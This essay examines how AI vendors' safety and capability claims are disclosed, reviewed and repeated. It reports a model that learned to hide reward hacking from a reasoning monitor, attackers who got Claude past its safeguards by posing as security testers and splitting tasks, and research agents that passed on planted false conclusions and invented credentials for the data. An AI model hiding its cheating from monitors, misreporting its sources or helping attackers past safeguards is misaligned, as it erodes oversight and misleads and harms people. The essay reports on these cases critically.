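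Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can show that a general-purpose AI system is safe, because people can use it in effectively unlimited ways. He compares this to medicine, where trials can't cover every kind of patient but still make claims about a treatment easier to challenge. He also coded a pilot sample of ten research papers on alignment. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. With so few papers and only one coder, this is a rough indication at best, but it suggests that researchers admit uncertainty more often than they let others investigate it.

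### The impacts that get less attention

Safety, broadly defined, includes a model's effects on its users, the workers who label its training data and the environment. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined what developers disclose about these effects. The researchers collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders.

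Each report received a score from 0 to 3 for its level of detail on each of seven topics. It got 0 for not mentioning the topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret them. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' reports averaged 2.64.

Part of that gap comes from how the researchers collected the material. They found outside studies by searching for each topic, so a study of bias was included because it had measured bias, while a developer's report scored zero on every topic it skipped. Comparing developers' reports with one another over time is more informative. The table combines the study's quarterly averages for release reports into yearly averages, with each model weighted equally.

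| Topic | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Financial costs | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Data and moderation labor | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

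Environmental reporting fell the furthest. Some of the change may reflect which developers released models each year, since there were only 17 models in 2022 and 74 in 2024. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies, including Meta, Google and Anthropic. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early models, including the first two generations of Llama, but only vaguely for its most recent release.

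The decline in bias reporting is less certain than the decline in environmental reporting, because the average score for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter of the study, although that quarter included only 11 models. Reporting on privacy and labor was low from the start. Only about 8 percent of the release reports covered the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

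To find out why, the researchers interviewed ten people who worked for commercial and nonprofit developers. One said companies often run these evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The same person described bias as "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said companies stay silent about the environment because they don't want to look bad. Sensitive content got more attention, partly because corporate customers worry that an offensive answer will damage their reputation.

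Some of the gaps weren't strategic. Interviewees also complained that good tests don't exist for many social impacts and take a long time to design. This is a reasonable explanation for the low scores on privacy, but not for those on energy use, which developers had reported in more detail a few years earlier. Outsiders can test a model for bias without the company's help, but they need the company to tell them how much electricity it took to train the model and what it paid its data labelers.

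The scores measure how much developers disclosed, not how good their tests were, so a thorough account of a bad test could earn a 3. The study also excluded joint evaluations with organizations such as METR and AISI because those evaluations cover other dangers, like biological weapons. A vendor could therefore document catastrophic risks carefully and still score close to zero.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

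In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company had rated the same risk "very low" in February. Anthropic didn't claim to have ruled out misalignment, and its list of limitations includes the possibilities that its models have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes and that their abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as they get larger.

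Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had read the internal version, and some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

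Anthropic and METR therefore agree on the rating but not on how well the report supports it. The difference matters for the next model because good safeguards might keep working as models improve, but a safety argument that depends on limited capabilities gets weaker with every improvement. Those capabilities are also difficult to measure. In June, METR could not find the limits of Mythos 5 even with its hardest tasks.

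Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it on the risk report alone. Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers say the company's feedback didn't change their conclusions. U.S. Radium, by contrast, tried to keep the Drinkers' findings private.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March about an earlier model, found the evidence "generally clearly represented". But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported the February report's argument that the risk from automated research was very low.

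Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can verify such claims yet, because companies state them too imprecisely to confirm or refute. For example, it is hard to say what observation, short of a catastrophe, would prove a rating of "low" wrong. A claim that monitoring catches 90 percent of deliberately planted attacks would be much easier to check. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants companies and outside investigators to publish more of the evidence itself so that other scientists can form their own views.

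### Disclosures against a vendor's interest

Google's October report includes a finding that a company concerned only with its image might have left out. The finding involves reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score during training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check that reasoning for signs of cheating. In one training run, Google accidentally penalized a model for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning.

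*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the report. Hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent during training, but traits associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks not mentioned in the model's reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

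This could make a monitor considerably less reliable. Suppose that 20 percent of a model's solutions are hacks, and that a monitor catches every hack the model mentions but no others. At the start of the run, a solution that passed the monitor would have about a 3 percent chance of being a hack. By the end, the chance would be about 8 percent, even if the model hacked no more often. If Google had published only the 61 percent drop, the result would have looked like progress.

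The admission was not especially damaging to Google. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, and Google used the result to explain why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Still, Google revealed a mistake in its training and gave critics a reason to ask about other runs. The finding is easier to believe than a flattering one, because Google had little to gain from exaggerating it.

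In August, Anthropic also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 it had not run the filters that block help with biological weapons on its contractors' roughly 133 million chats. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, discusses several other admissions, including that Anthropic had trained a production model directly on misaligned behavior. The Next Web considered the missing filters the most serious disclosure in Anthropic's report, but most news coverage led with the change in the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low".

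## How does a vendor's claim come to be repeated as fact?

A reader who followed Anthropic's August risk report only through the news might never have learned about the missing bioweapon filters. A claim can change each time someone passes it on. A citation chain is the series of documents between a claim's first source and the text that now cites it. An AI vendor's claim often passes from the company's announcement to a news story, then to an analyst's report or a preprint, then to a policy paper. AI systems that search the web to answer questions draw on all of these documents.

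Writers tend to drop different details at each step. The company puts a number in its announcement and leaves the test settings for a longer document, if it publishes them at all. A reporter with 500 words usually keeps the company's name but has no room to describe the sample. An analyst who cites the news story may lose track of who did the measuring, because the footnote now names a newspaper. Someone writing a policy paper needs a sentence that a minister can act on, and may cut "we estimate". An AI system may then find the claim in all four places and report that several sources agree.

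### From press release to news story

The best evidence on how announcements become news comes from health research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles they described and the 668 resulting news stories. The researchers looked for advice more direct than the article's, causal claims based only on correlations, and conclusions about people drawn from studies of animals, cells or simulations. Between 33 and 40 percent of the relevant releases contained each type of exaggeration.

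| Type of exaggeration | News stories that exaggerated when the release did | News stories that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 81% | 18% |
| People from animals or cells | 86% | 10% |

At these rates, about three quarters of the news stories with exaggerated advice were based on press releases that had already exaggerated it. Reporters added some exaggeration themselves, but more often they repeated the university's.

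The study can't prove that more careful releases would have produced more careful news, because press officers and reporters may be inclined to exaggerate the same findings. It does suggest that a press office would lose little coverage by being more careful. Releases with exaggerated advice got news coverage 59 percent of the time and the others 52 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Caveats were rare, but releases that included one about a causal claim were covered at least as often as those that didn't.

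Sumner and colleagues studied university press releases about health research, so their percentages don't apply to AI companies. Their method might not work there either. They measured exaggeration by comparing each release with the peer-reviewed article it described, but a vendor's announcement is often the only account of the test.

Critics of AI coverage offer more opinion than data. In an interview for Hendrix (2026), *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, the investigative journalist Marché Arends called many journalists "stenographers" who repeat the industry's narratives without asking how or why. Jascha Bareis, a political scientist, argued in the same interview that reporters who want clicks have a reason to amplify a chief executive's boldest statements, though neither critic offered a count.

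### A statistic without a source

Language models are supposedly "34% more likely" to use words such as "definitely" and "certainly" when their answers are wrong. People credit the figure to "MIT research, January 2025". Ashton (2026), in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, tried to find that research but could trace the figure only from a 2026 report by Suprmind to a 2025 report by All About AI, which gave no source for it.

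The statistic is easy to believe because something like it is true. Ashton points to published studies showing that a model's stated confidence is an unreliable guide to its accuracy. But those studies don't contain the 34 percent figure, and without the original research nobody can say which models the figure covers or what questions they answered. Even if the figure were correct, it would be less alarming than it sounds. If a model got 20 percent of its answers wrong and were 34 percent more likely to write "definitely" in a wrong answer than in a right one, about 25 percent of its "definitely" answers would be wrong.

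A failed search doesn't prove that no such study exists. It also doesn't show whether anyone with a stake in the number produced it, so this may be an ordinary mistake rather than manufactured certainty. The case does show how easily a number can keep being repeated, since an author who found both industry reports could cite two sources and name a famous university without having any evidence for the number.

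Ashton disclosed that she used AI tools to draft her paper and find sources. She then downloaded the primary sources and checked the citations herself, which is the kind of work that exposes a chain like this one.

### The attack that was 80 to 90 percent AI

The second chain has a public source. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described an operation the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. They broke the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. They targeted about 30 organizations and got into "a handful" of them. Anthropic wrote that the AI had carried out 80 to 90 percent of "tactical operations" independently.

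The word "tactical" excludes much of what people did. They chose the targets, built the software that directed Claude, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, and made the final decisions about which data to take. Anthropic inferred the AI's share from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, without saying what unit it was counting. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The human share of those examples would be around 4 percent if measured in time and nearly all if measured in major decisions, while Anthropic's overall estimate was 10 to 20 percent.

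Anthropic listed some important limitations. Claude "frequently overstated findings" and occasionally made things up, including login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. The company could also see only what happened in Claude, so it couldn't count any work the attackers did by hand or with another company's model. The true human share may have been larger.

Anthropic was the first to drop the word "tactical". In a shorter summary published on its website under the same title, it wrote that the attackers had used AI to perform 80 to 90 percent "of the campaign". Anthropic also wrote at first that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". Anyone who copied the original sentence before the correction exaggerated the speed by a factor of hundreds.

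Reporters generally attributed the figure to Anthropic but described it in different ways. Fortune (2025) applied it to the work done in the attack and also reported the company's doubts about fully autonomous attacks. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) applied it to "the intrusion lifecycle". The headline of Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack campaign* gave only the top of the range, though it ended with "Anthropic claims" and the article quoted the sentence about tactical work.

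Twelve days later, Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) called the operation "the first documented case of an AI-orchestrated cyberattack". Anthropic had written "what we believe is the first documented case" of an attack carried out largely without people. Axios wasn't much bolder than the company, which also left out "we believe" in its next sentence, about a related first.

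### What Congress heard

The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) was more careful than much of the press. In its letter asking Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, it kept the word "tactical", credited the estimate to Anthropic and mentioned the fabricated results, but it left out that Anthropic could see only Claude. The committee fairly described the operation as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in the headline of its press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

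Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified on December 17. The House Committee on Homeland Security's printed record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), contains his opening remarks and a longer written statement. The table compares them with the earlier documents.

| Document | What the AI did 80 to 90 percent of | Mentions how few break-ins succeeded | Mentions Claude's false results |
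|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full report | "tactical operations" | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, web summary | "the campaign" | Yes | Yes |
| House Committee on Homeland Security, letter | "the tactical workload" | Partly ("several") | Yes |
| Graham, opening remarks | "the work that previously required humans" | Yes | No |
| Graham, written statement | "campaign tasks" | Yes | Yes |

Graham's written statement was in some ways franker than the web summary. He wrote that the models "frequently hallucinated", not "occasionally" as in the summary, and that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator" at several points. His opening remarks to Congress did not mention the hallucinations.

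Josh Brecheen, who chairs one of the two subcommittees, had already told the hearing that the attack showed such campaigns could run "with little to no human interaction". His sentence and Graham's are in the same government volume, and a later author could cite either. Readers had a similar choice with the Senate hearing record that contains Joseph Flannery's crop yields for radium fertilizer.

An analyst's account of the hearing introduced a new error. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, published by the cybersecurity training organization SANS, Lee wrote that the group had attacked "approximately 30 US targets". Anthropic had described roughly 30 global targets, and Graham's written statement referred to foreign governments and global companies. The mistake would matter to a policymaker because an attack on 30 American organizations calls for a different response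 from one spread across several countries.

### What outsiders could check

Security researchers complained that Anthropic had given them almost no information they could use. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Kevin Beaumont criticized the company for publishing no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that attackers leave in a system. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report "a marketing stunt". The Stack quoted a consultant who rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

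Graham told Congress that Anthropic had shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI companies, so some outsiders did receive evidence. Publishing the indicators would have let many more organizations search their own systems for the same attackers, but it wouldn't have settled the 80 to 90 percent figure. An address or a suspicious file can show that someone broke in, but only Anthropic's records of what people asked Claude to do, and what it did next, could show how the work was divided.

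The critics couldn't show that the figure was wrong, for the same reason, and some of them had interests too. When the report alarmed a US senator, Yann LeCun told him that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written in their favor. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which competes with Anthropic.

Anthropic's interest was mixed. Admitting that its safeguards had failed was embarrassing for a company that sells itself on safety. But it also said that Claude could do the work of "entire teams of experienced hackers" and argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defense, so a customer could read the report as either a warning or a product demonstration.

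Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, argued in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that AI-enabled attacks are here to stay "whatever the details of this particular campaign". The UK AI Security Institute's later test, in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its simulated target and affected real organizations, makes that hard to dispute. An organization can decide whether to improve its defenses without knowing if the AI's share of the work was 50 or 90 percent. But forecasting how many skilled people such an attack will require depends on that figure, which remains one company's estimate.

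### Counting the same evidence five times

Repetition makes an estimate like Anthropic's look better supported than it is. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, then sees a vendor's report that would be three times as likely to appear if the claim were true as if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, and the probability rises from 50 to 75 percent.

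Now suppose the reader sees five papers that all repeat the vendor's report, and takes them for five separate investigations. The reader multiplies the odds by three each time:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

Odds of 243 to 1 correspond to a probability of 99.6 percent. But the five papers contain only the vendor's evidence, so the probability should still be 75 percent. The reader has become nearly certain without learning anything new. In the same way, hundreds of articles cited Porter and Jick's letter without adding data on any new patients.

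A repetition is some evidence for a claim if its author might have refused to repeat the claim had it been false. If a newspaper prints every true claim it receives but rejects half of the false ones, its story is twice as likely to appear when the claim is true. Odds of 3 to 1 that the claim is true therefore rise to 6 to 1, or about 86 percent. A second newspaper that relies on the first one's checking adds no further evidence. It's hard to see how any newspaper could have checked Anthropic's percentage without the company's records.

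Eleven of the 12 footnotes in the House Committee on Homeland Security letter cite Anthropic's report, and the other cites a *Wall Street Journal* story published the same day. A reader who only glanced at the page would see a dozen citations, though the committee didn't hide where they led. SecureWorld likewise credited its account to "both" Anthropic's report and the *Journal*. The *Journal* story is a second source only for what its reporters learned from someone other than Anthropic.

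AI systems that do research can make this worse, because they read many documents quickly and don't always check where the evidence came from. For *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah altered real datasets to support false or exaggerated conclusions and placed them where AI research agents could find them. They then had agents running Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro investigate topics such as the safety of self-driving cars. Across 450 runs, the agents detected the manipulation 6 percent of the time and reported the planted conclusion without any caveat about half the time.

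The agents sometimes gave the data credentials that were not in its description. For example, they said it came from a preregistered study, meaning one with a plan published in advance. A human author who shortens a claim usually just leaves out a qualifier.

These datasets were deliberate fakes, so the test was harsher than one using a vendor's honest but incomplete figure, and newer models have since replaced the three tested. When Gyevnár and colleagues told the agents to check where a dataset came from, by looking for papers that used it and comparing it with related data, the agents did not report the planted conclusion as fact in any run. They could already do much of this checking but hadn't done it without being told.

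### References that nobody opened

A reader can avoid double counting by following each citation back to its source, but several recent official documents suggest that people often don't. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) describes cases in which public bodies in the European Union, South Africa and the United States published faulty or invented references.

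In the American case, a health report from the government's Make Our Children Healthy Again initiative cited studies that didn't exist and misattributed others. According to George, the *Washington Post* found that dozens of its footnotes contained "oaicite", a marker that OpenAI's software leaves in citations.

In South Africa, journalists found that at least six of the 67 academic citations in a draft national AI policy were fabricated. The Cabinet had already approved the draft for public comment. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it on April 26. He said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations "without proper verification", and he promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026).

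The European case involved two reports from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, became suspicious when links in the reports didn't work. heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports* says that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of them were wrong. One of the faulty addresses, supposedly on Microsoft's site, contained the name APT29 for a Russian hacking group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, which suggests that the link was not just to a page that had moved. "All it would have taken was one click," said Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers. ENISA admitted "human errors" and said it had used AI for "minor editorial revisions".

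Checking one footnote would probably not have been enough. A reviewer who opened ten of the 492 footnotes at random would have had about a 42 percent chance of opening at least one of the 26 bad ones. Opening 50, which would take an afternoon, would have raised that chance to about 94 percent. For the South African draft, checking ten citations would have given a reviewer a 64 percent chance of finding a fake.

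Somebody caught these cases, so they can't show how often officials check their references. A sentence can also be true even if its reference is invented. And nobody seems to have gained from these inventions, whereas a vendor gains when its figure is repeated. The cases are still a bad sign for vendor claims, because a reviewer who doesn't notice that a source doesn't exist won't notice that a real source supports only a weaker claim.

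*ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) says in a section on AI that more than 80 percent of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 reportedly used AI "to some extent". The footnote cites a report by KnowBe4, a company that sells anti-phishing training.

The executive summary, eight pages earlier, states that AI-supported phishing reportedly made up more than 80 percent of "observed social engineering activity worldwide". Social engineering means tricking people into giving access, and it includes phone calls and fake websites as well as email. If emails were half of this activity and the rest involved no AI, the share would be closer to 40 percent. The summary gives no footnote for the figure and leaves out the qualifier "to some extent".

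ENISA edited the report's references in December 2025 and again in January 2026. The January version still has the sentence about social engineering worldwide.

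## How much of the evidence that policymakers receive comes from AI vendors?

ENISA took its phishing figure from a company that sells anti-phishing training, but one footnote can't show how much of what officials read comes from vendors. In the United States, researchers can count some of this material. Before a federal agency issues a rule, it generally has to publish a draft, invite written comments and consider them. Most agencies post the comments online, including any evidence they cite.

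### Comments to US agencies

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 40 dockets, the public files on proposed rules or requests for information. All 40 were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. However, the table for one of the study's main statistical models lists only 26 dockets. The 40 dockets received 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, then removed duplicates, mass-campaign letters and supplementary files, which left 2,664 comments.

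A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted the links, footnotes and references. In a check against human annotations, it found 81 to 90 percent of the citation material, and nearly a fifth of what it extracted was wrong. The researchers then sorted the citations by type, mostly with simple rules, and used Claude Opus 5 to look up many of the unclear ones. Of the 26,540 citations they classified, 54 percent were to websites, 20 percent to research articles, 19 percent to government documents and 6 percent to legal sources.

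Longer comments contain more citations, so the table compares commenters at equal comment length. The last column applies each ratio to the study's estimate for a business comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations relative to business (95% interval) | Citations in a typical comment |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 (1.74 to 3.32) | 9.6 |
| Civil society organization | 2.32 (1.83 to 2.95) | 9.3 |
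| Government body | 2.15 (1.29 to 3.59) | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 (1.33 to 2.08) | 6.7 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 (0.48 to 0.79) | 2.5 |

For research articles alone, the rate for universities was about eight times the rate for businesses. But the study counts any company as a business, whether it builds AI or is a bank that uses it, so it can't show whether AI vendors cite more or less than other firms.

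### Why the study found little sign of capture

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for regulatory capture that works through the volume and complexity of the technical material an industry submits. In comments on AI, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, whereas information capture would be expected to lead them to supply more. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of capture.

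They had also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations. About half of business comments contained a self-citation, but that rate didn't differ reliably from other groups' rates. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55 percent of the 3,817 self-citations, and only 10 of those 38 were businesses.

This is good evidence about footnotes, but vendors may make claims without them. If a company tells the agency in writing that its own testing found no problem and cites nothing, the study doesn't count that claim as evidence. The researchers also don't know what was on the websites that made up more than half of all citations. These could include system cards on vendors' websites, newspaper stories and advocacy groups' blog posts.

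Of the 3,812 research works that the study counted for organizations, 117, or about 3 percent, were companies' own research that they cited themselves. This is the study's closest measure of vendors' share of the evidence. It may overstate that share because the 117 include research by companies that don't build AI. But it also leaves out vendor papers that universities, advocacy groups or other companies cited, and those could easily outnumber the 117.

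Tran and colleagues overinterpret their findings about the other groups. They borrow a distinction between "issue advocates", who narrow a policymaker's choices, and "honest brokers", who widen them. They count civil society organizations as honest brokers because these cite every type of source more often than businesses do. But an advocacy group can cite research, laws and government reports that all support the same ban. The researchers describe these groups as "drawing on whatever sources support their position", and they acknowledge that their data don't record which options a comment endorses.

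The study did not measure lobbying, congressional testimony or media coverage, where Tran and colleagues think industry has an enormous advantage. Logan Graham's statement to Congress about the Claude cyberattack, for instance, would not appear in their data. They also can't say what effect the comments had. They cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may discuss a comment mainly to show a court that it considered it.

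### What a preprint citation means

Of the 4,451 citations to research whose publication status the researchers established, 41.9 percent were to preprints. When businesses cited their own research, the share was 64.1 percent, compared with 48.6 percent for civil society organizations and 38.5 percent for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, 75 of them to preprints, and a few companies with long reference lists could account for much of it.

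In Tran and colleagues' table, businesses' own work made up 15.6 percent of the research that business commenters cited, and universities' work made up 40.3 percent. This contradicts their statement in the discussion that business commenters "most often refer to their own research." The data do tentatively show that when businesses cited their own research, they mostly cited work that had not yet passed peer review.

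Tran and colleagues compare the 41.9 percent with a finding they credit to Suh and Byrne, that the citation of preprints in AI policy documents rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 40 percent in 2024. Those figures may describe academic papers rather than policy documents. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025), a closely related study with the same first author, has similar numbers, but it counts academic papers about AI and policy and excludes official documents. When its counts for the United States, Europe and South Korea are added together, the share of papers citing at least one preprint rose from about 4 percent in 2015 to 38 percent in 2024.

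If Suh and Byrne counted in the same way, their percentage also measures something different from Tran's. If 40 percent of papers cited one preprint each and every paper had 50 references, preprints would make up less than 1 percent of all references. The use of preprints has risen, but that is weak evidence about what governments read. A qualifier may have been lost here between one academic paper and the next, with no vendor involved.

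A citation to a preprint is a weak indicator of the work's quality. Of the 921 different preprints cited in the comments, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and more of the recent ones probably will. Peer review can take six months to two years, by which time an AI model tested in the paper may no longer be in use. Preprints are also free to read, which matters to small organizations without journal subscriptions.

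University researchers write many preprints, while some company-managed work has appeared in respected journals, as Pfizer's articles on sertraline did under academics' names. Readers therefore need to know separately whether anyone reviewed a paper and whether its authors had a stake in the result. A company's preprint about its own product calls for particular caution, because no reviewer has had the chance to ask for the missing details.

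### Influence before a study appears

A regulator who relied only on peer-reviewed papers by academics could still receive evidence that a company had shaped. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this can happen, mostly using examples from Meta. The paper argues from cases and doesn't measure how common each practice is.

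A company can keep unwelcome findings to itself. Documents that Frances Haugen leaked from Meta revealed internal research on Instagram's harm to teenagers' mental health. More recently, four Meta employees gave Congress documents supporting their allegation that the company hid research on risks to children who used its apps and virtual reality headsets. Meta responded that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Social media companies routinely collect data on their users, so they are more likely than most manufacturers to come across harm without looking for it.

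A technology company can also publish mainly its favorable findings. Meta's researchers have reported that Facebook helps people cope with grief, improves well-being and gets voters to the polls. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that each finding may be true. They are more suspicious of a paper by Facebook employees that reported a substantial drop in hate speech after the company banned several key accounts. Facebook banned the accounts in response to a surge in hate speech during the protests of 2020, and hate speech was falling on other platforms too, so some of the drop might have happened anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper by Facebook on an intervention that failed, although some presumably have.

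Choices about statistics can have a similar effect. In research on the 2020 US election that Meta conducted with academics, temporarily leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6 percent reduction in votes for Donald Trump. If leaving had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance only 1.5 percent of the time (p = 0.015). The researchers adjusted the p-value to 0.076 because they were testing many outcomes, and reported no significant effect because this was above the usual cutoff of 0.05. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers had accepted p-values below 0.1.

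The adjustment was sound, because someone who runs 20 independent tests for effects that don't exist has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05. The problem is using a strict rule when looking for possible harms and a loose one when looking for benefits, even if each choice is defensible on its own.

During the same election research, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced the amount of harmful content on Facebook. It did not disclose them when the first papers came out, and the journals' reviewers didn't know that the researchers had studied the platform under unusual conditions.

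Funding and access to data affect which outsiders can study a company. Bak-Coleman and colleagues apply Holman and Bruner's idea of industrial selection, in which a company supports honest scientists whose methods already suit it. They also describe research that draws attention away from the product, such as a Facebook study that attributed polarization more to users than to the company's algorithm. Academics who depended on Meta for data waited almost two years to get it through a program called Social Science One. After publishing several papers, they learned that the dataset was missing nearly half of the users whose political leanings had been identified. Nobody has shown that the error was deliberate, but the researchers had no other data to check the dataset against.

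The comparison with AI is imperfect because anyone can question a chatbot, while outsiders can't experiment on Facebook's recommendation system without the company's cooperation. Outsiders still depend on AI vendors for information about training data, internal tests and how customers use the models.

### Ties that readers can't see

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) measured one kind of influence. They collected 295 articles by 1,210 authors from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and several related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from these companies or written papers with their employees. They counted only ties recent enough to fall under the journals' disclosure rules, which look back three to five years.

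Forty-nine percent of the articles had ties to industry (95 percent interval 43 to 55), but a reader could identify a link from the article itself in only 20 percent. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had ties. Only 21 percent of the authors had ties, but the share of articles was higher because articles usually have several authors and the best-connected scientists published often. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of the years of company support and collaboration.

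Some editors also had ties to these companies. Of the articles with an academic editor, a third had one with recent links, and none of the articles disclosed this. The researchers estimate that industry had some connection to the writing or evaluation of 80 percent of the articles. That estimate is less certain, because they had to estimate the ties of anonymous reviewers from those of 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named.

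Policy documents had cited the 295 articles 745 times, and they cited the industry-linked ones more often than the rest. Industry-linked work was especially common in research on how people share misinformation and scarce in research on how the platforms work. This fits the suspicion that companies steer attention toward users, but the study can't show whether they changed researchers' interests or supported researchers who were already interested in users.

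A tie isn't evidence of bias, and the definition is broad. A scientist who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee counts as tied when writing about Twitter. But public records missed most of the funding that editors listed on their own CVs, so the true figures could be higher. The researchers disclosed some connections of their own, including conference accommodation that Google and Meta paid for and Microsoft funding for a center where two of them work. They didn't release their data or code, because either would identify individuals, which makes the findings harder to check. The 49 percent figure can't be assumed to hold for AI research, where ties could be more or less common.

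### Capture in news stories

News coverage is one of the channels that Tran and colleagues left out. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of *New York Times* reporting on AI in which 67 percent of the quotations came from technology companies and 6 percent from civil society. They also sort the ways companies influence regulation into 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and private meetings to hyping technologies and publishing "speculative studies". They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news stories.

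The total depends heavily on which stories Birhane and colleagues read. Researchers had collected 25 of the stories because they dealt with capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around major AI summits, with headlines containing words such as "openai", "antitrust" or "regulat". Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the Reuters stories. Birhane and colleagues found no capture in 11 of the Reuters stories, and they state that their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs.

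The two people who read each story also often disagreed about what counted. Before discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 stories, and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, which is normal, but another team could reach a different total. Many of the instances also have little to do with evidence, because the list of mechanisms includes breaking or misreading copyright and privacy laws. The study is therefore more useful as a list of things to look for than as a count.

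### Numbers that only the vendor has

Policymakers sometimes depend on vendors for the number that decides whether a rule applies. The main example is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act set a threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on the most advanced models set one at 10^26. Regulators chose compute partly because it gives a rough idea of a model's abilities before anyone tests the model.

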